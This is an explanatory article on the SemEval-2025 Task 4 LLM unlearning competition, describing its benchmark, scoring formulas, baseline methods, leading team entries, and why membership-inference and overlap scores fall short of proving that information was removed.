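# What Anil Ramakrishna's unlearning shared task shows about whether LLM unlearning works

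## How the task defined and measured unlearning (2024)

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model to remove the influence of chosen training data. For large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, these data are usually documents, such as a copyrighted novel or a page that gives a private person's address. In September 2024, nine researchers released the data for SemEval-2025 Task 4, a public competition on LLM unlearning. SemEval, the International Workshop on Semantic Evaluation, hosts yearly language-processing contests in which many teams work on the same problem and the organisers score every team the same way.

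Anil Ramakrishna led the task. His CV from that period lists him as a senior applied scientist in Amazon's responsible AI team; *From Interpretability to Control* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, lists him at Meta. He produced the findings with eight co-organisers from Amazon and four universities. *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports on the competition, and *LUME* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports on its benchmark, the fixed set of documents, questions and measures on which the organisers tested every method.

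### Memorisation and the cost of retraining

An LLM learns by repeatedly predicting the next word of a text, while the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the true next word more likely. Most of the improvement comes from learning general patterns of grammar and fact. But a telephone number has no pattern to learn, so the model can predict its digits well only by storing them. The same is true of the exact wording of a story, which the model can store once it has seen the story often enough. A user who later types the opening of such a text may get the rest back word for word, which researchers call regurgitation. Ramakrishna and colleagues, citing earlier measurements by Nicholas Carlini and others, note that larger models carry more of this risk.

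Developers often learn of the problem only after training, when testers get a model to reproduce text it was trained on. They also receive deletion requests from outside. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people have their personal data erased (the "right to be forgotten"), and authors and newspapers have sued over the use of their work. The sure remedy is to remove the documents and retrain from scratch. For an LLM, that means repeating the most expensive step in building it, and a developer who receives a steady stream of requests would have to do this for each one.

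Retraining a model without the data is exact unlearning, and researchers have looked for ways to get the same guarantee with less computation. In the winning team's paper, *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Premptis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) trace the idea back to a scheme that splits the training data into shards, so that a deletion request requires retraining only on the shard that held the document. A developer has to set this up before training, so it doesn't help with a model that has already been trained as a whole.

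Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model, usually with a short period of further training, to try to bring it close to what retraining would have produced. It takes far less computation than retraining but lacks its guarantee. It can also damage abilities the model should keep. Georgiev, Park and colleagues give the example of making a model forget Harry Potter. Wrecking its performance on the books would probably also make it lose a good deal of ordinary English, which makes up much of their text.

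In the LUME paper, Ramakrishna and colleagues call an unlearning algorithm effective if it meets three conditions:

1. It removes the information in question.
2. It uses an amount of computation in keeping with the size of the data it removes.
3. It preserves the model's overall performance, so that the result resembles a model trained without those data.

The end of the third condition matters most. The natural standard of success is the retrained reference, a model trained in the same way but without the deleted documents, although the competition never compared an entry with one. Such a model may still guess some things about a person from training data about other people, and an unlearned model that guesses equally well has not failed.

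### The documents and the target models

The benchmark has three kinds of document, which the organisers numbered as tasks. They split each kind almost evenly into a forget set, which the model should unlearn, and a retain set, which it should remember.

| Documents | Forget | Retain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1: synthetic short stories | 199 | 194 | 393 |
| Task 2: synthetic biographies with personal details | 203 | 202 | 405 |
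| Task 3: real Wikipedia biographies | 295 | 294 | 589 |
| All | 697 | 690 | 1,387 |

The even split makes the problem harder than in most earlier experiments, which removed a small amount of data and had plenty of other text to keep the model stable.

The organisers used random generators to pick a genre, one to four character names and a place for each story, then had Mixtral 8x7B, an openly available LLM, write 150 to 200 words around them. Two of the organisers read each story and threw out those that resembled earlier ones. Each synthetic biography describes an invented person with a random name, birthday and telephone number, a US Social Security number in a range beginning with 900 that the authorities never issue, and a home address that joins a street in one state to a city and postcode in another. Email addresses follow the pattern firstname_lastname@me.com. This pattern shows one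 reason the retrained reference matters, since a model that had read only the retained biographies could learn it and correctly give a stranger's email address without having seen it.

The invented text avoids a problem with an earlier benchmark, MUSE, which used news articles and the Harry Potter books. A model trained on the internet has also been trained on Wikipedia articles and social media posts about Harry Potter. If it still gives the name of Harry's school after unlearning the books, nobody can tell whether the unlearning failed or the answer came from another source. No other document mentions the characters of a story that Mixtral wrote for the test, so any details about them that the model still reproduces must come from that story. The Wikipedia biographies have the same problem as MUSE, since facts about real people appear on other pages, but the organisers wanted one task on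 real data. They took the biographies from Dolma, the public corpus originally used to train the target models.

The target models for unlearning were two versions of OLMo, an openly released LLM, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The organisers chose OLMo for its permissive licence and published training data. They fine-tuned both versions (trained them further) on all the documents in the forget and retain sets until the models had memorised them completely, so every entry started from a model that could reproduce the whole forget set. The 7-billion-parameter model kept its general knowledge after this fine-tuning.

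### Why teams sent in code

In most shared tasks, teams submit a trained model and the organisers test it on unseen data. That does not work for unlearning, because an algorithm needs access to the documents it must remove. If the organisers had released the final forget and retain sets, a team could have trained the original OLMo on the retain set alone and scored well. This would have come close to exact unlearning, at least for the invented documents, which the original OLMo had not been trained on, but it would not have shown how to repair a model already in use.

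The teams developed their methods on a public portion of the data, already split 80/20 into training and validation sets, and submitted working Python scripts. The organisers ran each script on private forget and retain sets, using one Amazon cloud machine with eight A100 graphics processors, and tested the resulting model. They discarded any run that exceeded a fixed time limit, which was the contest's only check on computational efficiency, the second condition of the LUME definition. Each team could submit up to five versions, and the best one that finished in time and kept the model usable went on the leaderboard. Several teams had no access to a machine with more than one graphics processor and had never tested their code on one, and Ramakrishna and colleagues report that they had to modify almost all of the submitted files by hand.

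### The measures

**Regurgitation.** For each document the organisers picked a random point in the second half, gave the model everything before it and let the model continue. They compared the continuation with the true text by ROUGE-L, a measure built on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. They chose ROUGE for the weight it gives to recall, the share of the true text that turns up in the output. In its recall form it is

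ROUGE-L = length of longest common subsequence ÷ length of true text

Suppose a footballer's biography ends "transferred to Scarborough in August 1997" and the model writes "transferred to Scarborough in March 1998". Four of the six words match in order, so a retained document would score 0.67. For a document in the forget set, the organisers subtracted this from 1, giving 0.33, so that a higher score is always better.

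**Knowledge.** A model may be unable to recite a document and still know what was in it, so the organisers also asked questions. For the stories and the Wikipedia biographies Mixtral wrote a question with a single short answer, and three LLMs then tried to answer it with the document in front of them; if any of the three failed, the organisers dropped the question. For the invented people they used templates, one for each personal detail, on the pattern of "What is Jaquith Red's phone number?" The score is the share of questions on which the model's output matches the expected answer exactly, apart from capital letters:

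knowledge score = exact matches ÷ questions asked

The organisers again subtracted the exact-match score from 1 for the forget set. Exact matching is strict, so a model that gives the right birthday in a different date format gets no credit if the biography is in the retain set, and is counted as having forgotten the birthday if the biography is in the forget set.

**Task aggregate.** Three tasks, two sets and two tests make 12 scores, s₁ to s₁₂. The organisers combined them with the harmonic mean:

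task aggregate = 12 ÷ (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/s₁₂)

Unlike the ordinary average, the harmonic mean falls steeply when any one score is low, and it is zero when any score is zero. Two lazy strategies therefore get a task aggregate of zero: leaving the model alone, which gives perfect retain scores but forget scores of zero, and destroying the model, which gives the reverse.

**MIA score.** The regurgitation and knowledge scores depend on what the model writes, but a model can stop writing a text while traces of it remain in the parameters. To look for such traces, the organisers used a membership inference attack (MIA), which guesses from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. Their attack used loss, a number that is lower when the model predicts a text better. They compared the loss on Wikipedia biographies from the forget set with the loss on similar biographies that the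 model was not trained on. Clearly lower losses on the forget-set biographies are a sign that the model retains traces of them. The test did not use the stories or the invented biographies.

The AUC (area under the curve) sums up how well the loss separates the two groups. It is the probability that a randomly chosen text from the forget set has a lower loss than a randomly chosen unseen one. At 1 the attack separates them perfectly, and at 0.5 it does no better than a coin toss, which is the aim. An AUC near 0 is also a bad sign. There the model finds the "forgotten" texts more surprising than texts it never met, and an attacker who knows this can simply turn the guess round. Premptis and colleagues describe the two ends as under-unlearning, where the model retains the forget set, and over-unlearning, where the method has changed the model more than forgetting required. The score penalises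 both equally:

MIA score = 1 − 2 × |AUC − 0.5|

An AUC of 0.5 earns 1. An AUC of 0.9 earns 0.2, and so does an AUC of 0.1.

**Utility.** The organisers used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, to measure what the model could still do after unlearning. The score is the share of correct answers. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.494 before unlearning, and the organisers excluded from the official ranking any entry that brought it below 0.371, 75% of its original score. Without this floor, a crude method could ruin the model and still do well on the MIA score, because a model that produces nonsense for every text may no longer show signs of having been trained on any of them. The organisers set no floor for the smaller model because its MMLU score was close to random guessing from the start.

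**Final score.** The last step is an ordinary average:

final score = (task aggregate + MIA score + MMLU accuracy) ÷ 3

### A worked example

The winning entry on the 7-billion-parameter model, from the National Technical University of Athens, had these 12 scores, with those for the forget set already reversed:

| | Regurgitation, forget | Knowledge, forget | Regurgitation, retain | Knowledge, retain |
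|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.963 | 0.966 | 0.493 | 0.758 |
| Task 2 | 0.986 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| Task 3 | 0.979 | 0.951 | 0.556 | 0.844 |

The reciprocals of the 12 scores add up to 14.509, so the task aggregate is 12 ÷ 14.509 = 0.827. The ordinary average of the 12 scores is 0.873. The aggregate is lower mostly because of the two regurgitation scores on retained documents, 0.493 and 0.556, whose reciprocals make up 3.83 of the total.

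The entry's MIA score was 0.847, so its AUC was about 0.08 from the ideal, at either 0.58 or 0.42. MMLU accuracy was 0.443, well above the floor. The final score is therefore (0.827 + 0.847 + 0.443) ÷ 3 = 0.706.

The final score has a practical range narrower than 0 to 1. A team that did nothing would get 0.165, because the untouched target model has a task aggregate of 0, an MIA score of 0 and an MMLU accuracy of 0.494. Perfect forgetting with no loss of utility would give (1 + 1 + 0.494) ÷ 3, or 0.831. Differences in MMLU accuracy between the floor of 0.371 and the starting level of 0.494 can change the final score by only about 0.04, whereas the task aggregate and the MIA score can each change it by up to 0.33.

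## What the standard methods and the teams achieved (early 2025)

The organisers ran four standard unlearning methods on the target models and gave the teams the results as baselines. Each method trains the model a little further, and the methods differ only in the loss they minimise. Most teams built on one or more of the four.

### The four standard methods

When a model gives the true next word a probability of p, its loss on that word is −log p. This is zero if the model is certain of the right word, and it grows as p falls. Let L(F) be the average loss on the forget set and L(R) the average loss on the retain set. Gradient ascent is ordinary training on the forget set with the sign reversed:

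loss = −L(F)

Each step now makes the forget set less likely, but this loss has no lowest value. Taking a word from near certainty to one chance in a million lowers it by 13.8, and going from one in a million to one in a trillion lowers it by another 13.8, although the model had in practice already stopped producing the word. In ordinary training the updates shrink as the model gets better at a text, but in gradient ascent they are largest when the text is already very unlikely. They also change parameters that the model needs for grammar and general knowledge, so it soon writes nonsense whatever the prompt, which researchers call catastrophic collapse. Premptis and colleagues note that people usually stop gradient ascent after a few steps for this reason, and that it becomes less stable as the forget set grows.

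Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

loss = −L(F) + L(R)

The first term is still unbounded, and the second directly protects only what is in the retain set. KL regularisation uses a different second term:

loss = −L(F) + KL(R)

At every point in a retained document, a model assigns a probability to each possible next word. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far these probabilities have moved from those of the original target model, and is zero if they have not moved. Minimizing it keeps the whole set of probabilities close to the original, whereas L(R) depends only on the probability of the true next word.

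Negative preference optimisation (NPO) changes the forget term itself. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, started from a common way of training chatbots, in which people compare two replies and the developer makes the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. They treated each text in the forget set as a rejected reply with no preferred one beside it. Let q be the probability the model now gives a text, divided by the probability the target model gave it before unlearning. The loss, averaged over the forget set, is

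loss = (2/β) × log(1 + q^β)

where β is a positive constant. As unlearning proceeds, q falls from 1 towards 0 and the loss also falls towards 0, where it stops. Differentiating it gives the size of each update relative to gradient ascent:

2q^β ÷ (1 + q^β)

This is 1 at the start, so NPO begins exactly like gradient ascent, then makes smaller updates on texts whose probability has already fallen. In *Atyaephyra at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Bronec and Helcl (2025) chose a β of 0.5 for their entry. At that value, a text at a hundredth of its original probability gets 18% of the gradient-ascent update, and a text at a ten-thousandth gets 2%.

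### How the baselines did

For the LUME paper, Ramakrishna and colleagues ran each method on the 7-billion-parameter model for 10 epochs (passes through the data) at a learning rate (step size) of 0.00001. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and KL regularisation each reduced the model's recall of both the forget set and the retain set from perfect to zero. NPO was slower, but recall of both sets was also falling towards zero. Retain-set recall recovered somewhat in later epochs only under gradient difference, as the L(R) term taught the model those documents again. The two sets hold the same kinds of document in the same style, so an update that makes one invented biography less likely will tend to make the others less likely too.

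A later version of the paper adds a fifth method, which leaves the target model unchanged and uses a small second model to steer its output. Ramakrishna and colleagues found that this avoided any loss of utility. However, the documents are still in the target model's parameters, and a membership inference attack detects them easily.

On the private test data, the four baselines scored as follows on the larger model:

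| Method | Task aggregate | MIA score | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0.912 | 0.269 | 0.394 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 0.382 | 0.348 | 0.243 |
| KL regularisation | 0 | 0.916 | 0.269 | 0.395 |
| NPO | 0.021 | 0.080 | 0.463 | 0.188 |

Gradient ascent destroyed the model, which scored 0.269 on MMLU, where guessing among the four options would give about 0.25. Yet its final score of 0.394 was higher than the 0.376 of the team that came fourth in the competition. The harmonic mean used for the task aggregate was zero, but the organisers then took an ordinary average of the three components, so a zero in one component still allows up to two-thirds of the maximum score. The model no longer treated the forget set differently from unseen text, which gave it an MIA score of 0.912, and (0 + 0.912 + 0.269) ÷ 3 is 0.394. Only the minimum MMLU accuracy of 0.371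 kept it out of the ranking. Gradient difference and KL regularisation also fell below that minimum. NPO stayed above it, but its final score was barely better than the 0.165 for a model with no unlearning applied.

These figures are a poor guide to what the methods can do when tuned. The organisers used the same training settings throughout, and Ramakrishna and colleagues report that the settings that over-unlearned the larger model under-unlearned the smaller one. Bronec and Helcl combined NPO with both kinds of retain term, raised the learning rate tenfold and trained for 20 epochs. Their final score on the public validation data averaged 0.489.

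### The leaderboard

The organisers received over 100 submissions from 24 teams (the abstract of their paper gives 26). These are the top five on the 7-billion-parameter model, with one disqualified entry:

| Team | Task aggregate | MIA score | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 |
| YNU | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 |
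| Mr. Snuffleupagus | 0.387 | 0.256 | 0.485 | 0.376 |
| ishumei-Chinchunmei | 0.496 | 0 | 0.481 | 0.326 |
| SHA256 (disqualified) | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 |

Two more teams report scores that would have put them fourth and fifth. *NeuroReset* (Bhavankar, Sevalia and colleagues) reports 0.420 and an "honorary mention", and *Cyber for AI at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (P and Garlapati, 2025) reports 0.409. The most likely reason they are missing from the ranking is the MMLU floor, which excluded several teams.

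AILS-NTUA, the team from Athens, won with gradient difference, the same loss that scored 0.243 as a baseline. It changed only how the training ran. The team split the forget set into chunks of 32 examples and trained on one chunk at a time, for five epochs each. Every update combined gradient ascent on one forget example with ordinary training on seven retain examples, one example for each of the machine's eight processors. Training on the whole forget set at once did clearly worse in the team's tests.

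The team also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original parameters and trains a small addition to them. A typical weight matrix W in the larger OLMo model has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million entries. LoRA replaces it with

W + s × BA

where s is a fixed scaling factor, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Training changes only the 131,072 entries of A and B, less than 1% of the number in W. This saves memory and time (a run took about 15 minutes, and the limit was an hour), and it restricts how far the model can drift.

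Premptis and colleagues also tried forgetting and retaining in separate, alternating phases. The forgetting phases damaged the model's recall of the retained documents, and the retaining phases brought back its recall of the forgotten ones. In the three runs they tabulate, the overlap between the model's output and the true text of the forget set never fell below 0.7. They suspect that training on the retain set returned the parameters to near their starting values. That would explain why mixing forget and retain examples within each update worked better.

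ZJUKLAB, from Zhejiang University, sought balance differently, by merging two models. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, trained two LoRA additions with the same loss, NPO plus both retain terms, but different settings. One model over-unlearned, with a task aggregate of 0.968 but an AUC of 0.022, which is close to a perfectly reversed ranking. The other under-unlearned, with a task aggregate of 0.659 and an AUC of 0.818. The team merged them with a procedure called TIES, which discards the smallest changes in each model, uses the larger changes to set a direction, up or down, for each parameter, and averages only the changes that agree with that direction.

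On the public data, the merged model had a task aggregate of 0.939, an AUC of 0.501 and a final score of 0.806, close to the 0.831 that perfect forgetting would earn. On the private data, the task aggregate was similar, at 0.944, but the MIA score dropped from 0.997 to 0.048. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to differences between the two datasets. If they are right, the balance depended on settings that happened to suit one set of documents, and a developer with a new deletion request would have to find it again.

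The SHA256 team, from Texas A&M University, tried to find where the model stores its facts (Agrawal and Huang, 2025, *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4*). They asked the model questions about the invented people and recorded its internal states. They then added random noise to the person's name, so that the model got the answer wrong, and restored the original states one position at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. Those states were in the first six layers. The team froze the rest of the model and trained those layers with a version of gradient difference that gives the retain set more weight whenever the loss on it rises.

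Agrawal and Huang's model had the highest final score of any entry, 0.711, but an MMLU accuracy of only 0.275. Its task aggregate of 0.964 requires high scores on the retain set, so the model could still reproduce the documents it was supposed to keep, even though it did little better than guessing on general knowledge. Good retain scores are therefore weak evidence that a model is intact, because they cover only a few hundred documents that the model was trained on throughout unlearning. The rest of its knowledge got no such training. Agrawal and Huang think their method overfitted because the private dataset was about twice the size of the public one. Premptis and colleagues describe the private dataset as close in size to the public training set, so the cause remains unclear.

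### What forgetting cost

Unlearning also lowered the winner's MMLU accuracy, from 0.494 to 0.443. If guessing scores 0.25, the winner's model lost about a fifth of its margin over guessing, compared with about nine-tenths for SHA256's.

Agrawal and Huang's experiments on the public data show a trade-off between the task aggregate and MMLU accuracy within a single system. Training both the attention and feed-forward blocks of the first six layers gave a task aggregate of 0.775 and MMLU accuracy of 0.410. Training only the feed-forward blocks kept MMLU at 0.477 but lowered the task aggregate to 0.572. *NLPART at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Sabzevari, Molazadeh Oskuee and colleagues, 2025) describes a cautious system that used NPO and supervised fine-tuning, and reports good results on the retain set but poor ones on the forget set. All teams' scores fall into two clusters, one on each side of the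 MMLU floor. Ramakrishna and colleagues take this as a sign that teams tuned their methods to stop just before crossing the floor.

The winner also lost much of its ability to recite retained stories and Wikipedia biographies. Its regurgitation scores on them were 0.493 and 0.556, while the target model had recited both perfectly. This loss may not matter, since hardly anyone needs a chatbot to recite a short story word for word, and recitation is what copyright holders object to. A model that could still discuss the retained stories but no longer quote them would arguably be an improvement, yet it would score lower on the benchmark.

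Losing verbatim recall may not be harmful in itself, but in this model it was partly a symptom of broken text generation, which is harmful. The examples of failed recitation are worse than paraphrase. One retained story continues word for word for two sentences and then turns into "10 10 10 10". A retained person's email address breaks off before ".com" and turns into digits. The model also failed about a quarter of the questions on retained stories (a knowledge score of 0.758). Some of these failures may be harmless, since exact matching gives no credit for a right answer followed by extra words. In one example from the public data, the model correctly named a band's two founders and then kept writing about the band's albums.

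### Damage that MMLU missed

Premptis and colleagues report that their best model often became incoherent on forgotten material and, more seriously, on general queries, where it mostly repeated itself. When asked for the birth date of an invented person in the forget set, it answered with a string of 25s. ZJUKLAB's model had the same fault and wrote "6 6 6".

A plausible explanation from Xu and colleagues is that the forget term in these losses makes the original words less likely without making any sensible alternative more likely. Training can therefore settle on whatever substitute is easiest to reach, which is a digit because the invented biographies contain so many telephone and Social Security numbers. The benchmark doesn't discourage this. A string of 10s shares no words with a forgotten story, so it gets a perfect forget score. A model that had never read the story would write a fluent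 guess and score worse, because some of its words would match the true text by chance.

The damage doesn't show up in MMLU because the test is multiple-choice, and a model that can no longer write a paragraph may still pick the right option out of four. To test for wider damage, Xu and colleagues wrote 50 common-knowledge questions, such as what the capital of France is, and modelled their form on the questions in the forget set. The score fell from 0.88 before unlearning to 0.35 after it. The test is small, and its similarity to the forget set means it probably overstates the harm to ordinary conversation. But the drop suggests that the model had learned to fail at a type of question as well as at particular facts. The team's MMLU accuracy in the competition was 0.471, among the better results.

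Gradient difference does not inevitably cause this repetition. Premptis and colleagues also trained a version that processed one example per update, which was too slow to submit. It corrected nearly all the incoherent examples they show, though it still answered questions about forgotten people with strings of 25s. Its MMLU accuracy rose to 0.519, higher than before unlearning. Its component scores average to a final score of 0.695, while runs with the submitted settings averaged between 0.72 and 0.75 on the same data. The competition's formula therefore ranks the more coherent model lower, because of its MIA score.

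### The smaller model

AILS-NTUA also won on the 1-billion-parameter model, scoring 0.688. SHA256 came second with 0.652, and Bronec and Helcl's team, Atyaephyra, came third with 0.586. A bug had stopped Atyaephyra's code after three epochs on the larger model, and the team fixed it before this round.

These results are a useful check on forgetting but a very weak one on utility. The small model scored about 0.27 on MMLU before unlearning, so it had almost no measurable general knowledge to lose. The top five entries ended between 0.242 and 0.250. Agrawal and Huang describe their entry as keeping 88% of baseline accuracy, but a model that answered at random would have kept about 93%. The method that lost SHA256 its place on the larger model therefore took second place here, with no sign that it was any safer.

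### "Is the task solved?"

Ramakrishna and colleagues ask this question in their own report on the competition and effectively answer no. They point to the winner's drop in MMLU accuracy and to the garbage its model produced for some prompts. They write that other teams preserved utility without improving on the task aggregate or the MIA score, and that balancing unlearning with utility remains an open problem. ZJUKLAB is a partial exception, since it beat the winner on both the task aggregate and MMLU, but it finished 0.219 behind overall because of its MIA score.

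## Why good scores did not prove removal (2025)

The ZJUKLAB team also distrusted the scores on which it did well. Xu and colleagues argue that a model can pass the regurgitation and knowledge tests while still containing the information, and that even a near-perfect MIA score doesn't prove the information is gone.

### Leaks that count as forgetting

ROUGE-L measures how closely a reply follows the expected wording. Xu and colleagues point out that a long reply in different words could reveal an email address while barely changing the score. In one invented biography that Premptis and colleagues print, the last 16 words give a woman's email address and then her home address. If an unlearned model instead wrote "write to biddy_lavender@me.com for details", only one of the 16 words would match, and the forget score would be 0.94 despite the leak.

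Exact matching fails in the same way when the model gives the right answer inside a longer sentence. The target model must have given only the answer before unlearning, since it scored perfectly, but unlearning can change the format. The winning model gave a correct but wordy reply about a band's founders, which would have counted as successful forgetting if the band had been in the forget set.

A model can also pass both tests by writing nothing. In their LUME experiments, Ramakrishna and colleagues found that NPO pushed the model towards empty replies. The membership test still easily identified the forget set, and they concluded that NPO had not truly removed the information.

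### One score for two opposite failures

To compute the AUC of the membership test, the organisers can pair every forget-set biography (a member) with every biography from outside the fine-tuning data (a non-member) and take the share of pairs in which the member has the lower loss. Suppose three members have losses of 1.1, 1.9 and 2.4, and three non-members have losses of 1.6, 2.2 and 2.8. The member has the lower loss in six of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.67. The target model, which had memorised the members, had an AUC of 1. Unlearning raises the losses on the members, so the AUC falls. If training goes on long enough, the AUC drops below 0.5 and approaches 0.

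The MIA score measures only how far the AUC is from 0.5, so it doesn't show the direction of a failure. ZJUKLAB's official score of 0.048 could come from an AUC of 0.976, which would mean the model kept clear traces of the texts it was meant to forget, or from an AUC of 0.024, which would mean it assigned them abnormally low probability.

Other evidence sometimes shows which side a model was on:

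| 7-billion-parameter model | MIA score | Possible AUCs | More likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO baseline | 0.080 | 0.96 or 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Gradient difference baseline | 0.382 | 0.81 or 0.19 | 0.19 |
| ishumei-Chinchunmei | 0 | 1 or 0 | 1 |
| AILS-NTUA | 0.847 | 0.58 or 0.42 | unclear |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.048 | 0.976 or 0.024 | disputed |

In LUME, Ramakrishna and colleagues ran the same two baselines with the same settings, and the results show whether each one under- or over-unlearned. NPO's AUC stayed high for all 10 epochs, which indicates under-unlearning, while gradient difference's AUC dropped below 0.5 after the seventh, which indicates over-unlearning. The ishumei-Chinchunmei model still answered about 40% of the forget-set questions correctly, so it had clearly under-unlearned.

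ZJUKLAB's case is harder to judge. In their report on the competition, Ramakrishna and colleagues took its MIA score of 0.048 as a sign that the information "was not completely removed" from the parameters. They had some grounds, because the team used NPO as its forget loss and the NPO baseline left strong traces. But they also seem to have read low MIA scores in general as under-unlearning. Their list of lessons links over-unlearning to low MMLU accuracy and under-unlearning to low MIA scores, although over-unlearning lowers the MIA score just as much.

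The team's own experiments suggest that the opposite cause, over-unlearning, is the better explanation. ZJUKLAB merged two models. On the public data, the over-unlearned one had an AUC of 0.022 and the under-unlearned one had 0.818. An official AUC of 0.024 would lie between these values. An AUC of 0.976 would mean that the merged model retained clearer traces than either parent had shown, while answering fewer than 1% of the forget-set questions correctly. (The 1% figure assumes that the organisers' table of detailed scores has the ZJUKLAB and YNU rows the wrong way round, because the rows reproduce the two teams' task aggregates only after a swap.) Results on the private documents may have differed from those on the public ones, but the raw AUC would settle the question.

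### How easily the score moves

Premptis and colleagues found that the winning method's AUC depended heavily on the number of epochs per chunk. Four epochs gave an AUC of 0.94 (under-unlearning) and an MIA score of 0.12, while seven gave an AUC of 0.29 (over-unlearning) and an MIA score of 0.58. The team used five epochs in its submission. ZJUKLAB's MIA score fell between the public and private data, which lowered its final score by 0.32, more than the gap between first and second place.

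The test is this sensitive because every method that keeps raising the loss on the forget set will at some point pass an AUC of 0.5. A team that stops there gets a perfect score, even if its model doesn't resemble one that never read the documents. Xu and colleagues raise this problem with their own result, since their merged model reached 0.501 on the public data and still produced strings of repeated digits.

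An attacker may be able to identify every forgotten document even when the AUC is 0.5. Suppose a method leaves half the members with lower losses than all the non-members, and the other half with higher losses than all the non-members. When each member is compared with each non-member, the member has the lower loss exactly half the time, so the AUC is 0.5 and the MIA score is 1. Yet an attacker who looked for unusually low or high losses would find every forgotten document. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) makes a related criticism of unlearning research in general. It argues that tests on random samples underestimate leakage, because some samples are much more exposed than others, and that researchers should compare each sample with its counterpart in a retrained model.

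### Whether membership tests work on language models

The organisers built their test with code from *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024), whose main finding was that such attacks barely work. Duan and colleagues ran five attacks on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and whose training data are public. They drew members from the training set and non-members from a test set that the data's developers had held back. No attack reached an AUC of 0.6 on any type of text except computer code. On Wikipedia articles, the loss attack on the largest model had an AUC of 0.516.

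Duan and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that developers train LLMs on enormous datasets and usually go through them about once, so a single document has little effect on the model. The second is that unseen documents often share text with the training data. On average, over 30% of the seven-word sequences in an unseen Wikipedia article also appeared in the training data.

This doubt applies only partly to the SemEval task. The target models had memorised the forget set, and an AUC of 1 before unlearning shows that the loss test could detect this. But the test becomes less sensitive as the traces get weaker. If unlearning reduces a memorised biography to the trace left by a single training pass, the AUC will be close to 0.5, although the model has still learned from the document. A good MIA score is therefore evidence that the model no longer has the text memorised, but only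 weak evidence that nothing is left.

The membership test also tends to miss training text whose wording has changed slightly. Duan and colleagues took texts of up to 200 words from the training data and replaced a single token (a word or part of a word) with a random one. The loss attack flagged none of the altered texts at a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of unseen texts. When they instead replaced 5% of the tokens with others of similar meaning, it flagged 2.3% of the Wikipedia texts. Someone who wants their details removed wants them gone in any wording, so the test shares ROUGE-L's main weakness.

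The choice of comparison group can also make results misleading. Several earlier researchers had reported AUCs above 0.7, using documents written after the model's training as non-members. Duan and colleagues repeated this with Wikipedia articles created from August 2023 onwards, while the members dated from before March 2020. The loss attack's AUC on the same 12-billion-parameter model rose from 0.516 to 0.680. Newer articles contain new names and events, which are harder to predict. *SoK* (2024), a critical review of these attacks, describes a classifier that uses only the words each text contains, without the language model. It separated members from non-members well above chance in every available dataset built this way. In one Wikipedia dataset, the most useful words were mostly years.

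### What stronger tests found

A text can have a low loss because the model trained on it or because it is easy to predict, and the loss test cannot distinguish between the two. In the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), the attacker addresses this by training many reference models, some with the text and some without it. The attacker then records the loss on the text in each group and checks which group the target model's loss fits better.

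Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 small LLMs to run this attack at scale. It clearly beat chance, but for models trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Repetition raised the AUC substantially. For a model with 44 million parameters, it was 0.620 after one pass through the dataset and 0.744 after two passes through half of it. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how easily they could detect a text and how easily they could extract it from the model, so neither a low regurgitation score nor a good MIA score can be used to confirm the other.

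*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) adds that earlier work overstated the attack's power. When developers take standard measures against overfitting, the attack's precision drops well below the near-perfect levels reported before, although its scores still rank texts usefully. The SemEval organisers, by contrast, overfitted their target models on purpose.

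For unlearned models, stronger attacks have mostly found more leakage. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) reports that a version of LiRA almost always did better than a simpler attack that applies one rule to all texts. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) considers an attacker who has the model from both before and after unlearning. In tests on an image classifier, the difference between the two versions revealed more about the deleted data than ordinary attacks on the original model did. Many of the retained samples also became easier to detect. A developer who updates a public model after each deletion request would give attackers both versions.

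The most direct evidence on LLMs comes from Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*. They looked for traces of unlearning across 258 models and four common types of method, and identified forget-set examples with up to 99% accuracy. At worst, then, a person's deletion request can reveal to an attacker that the model was trained on their data, even if nobody can extract the data any more.

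### The missing reference model

These problems would matter less if the organisers had compared each entry with a retrained reference. Ramakrishna and colleagues acknowledge that this is usual outside LLM research, where researchers test statistically whether the unlearned and retrained models behave alike. They say it is not feasible for LLMs because it would mean repeating pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) still gives the same reason.

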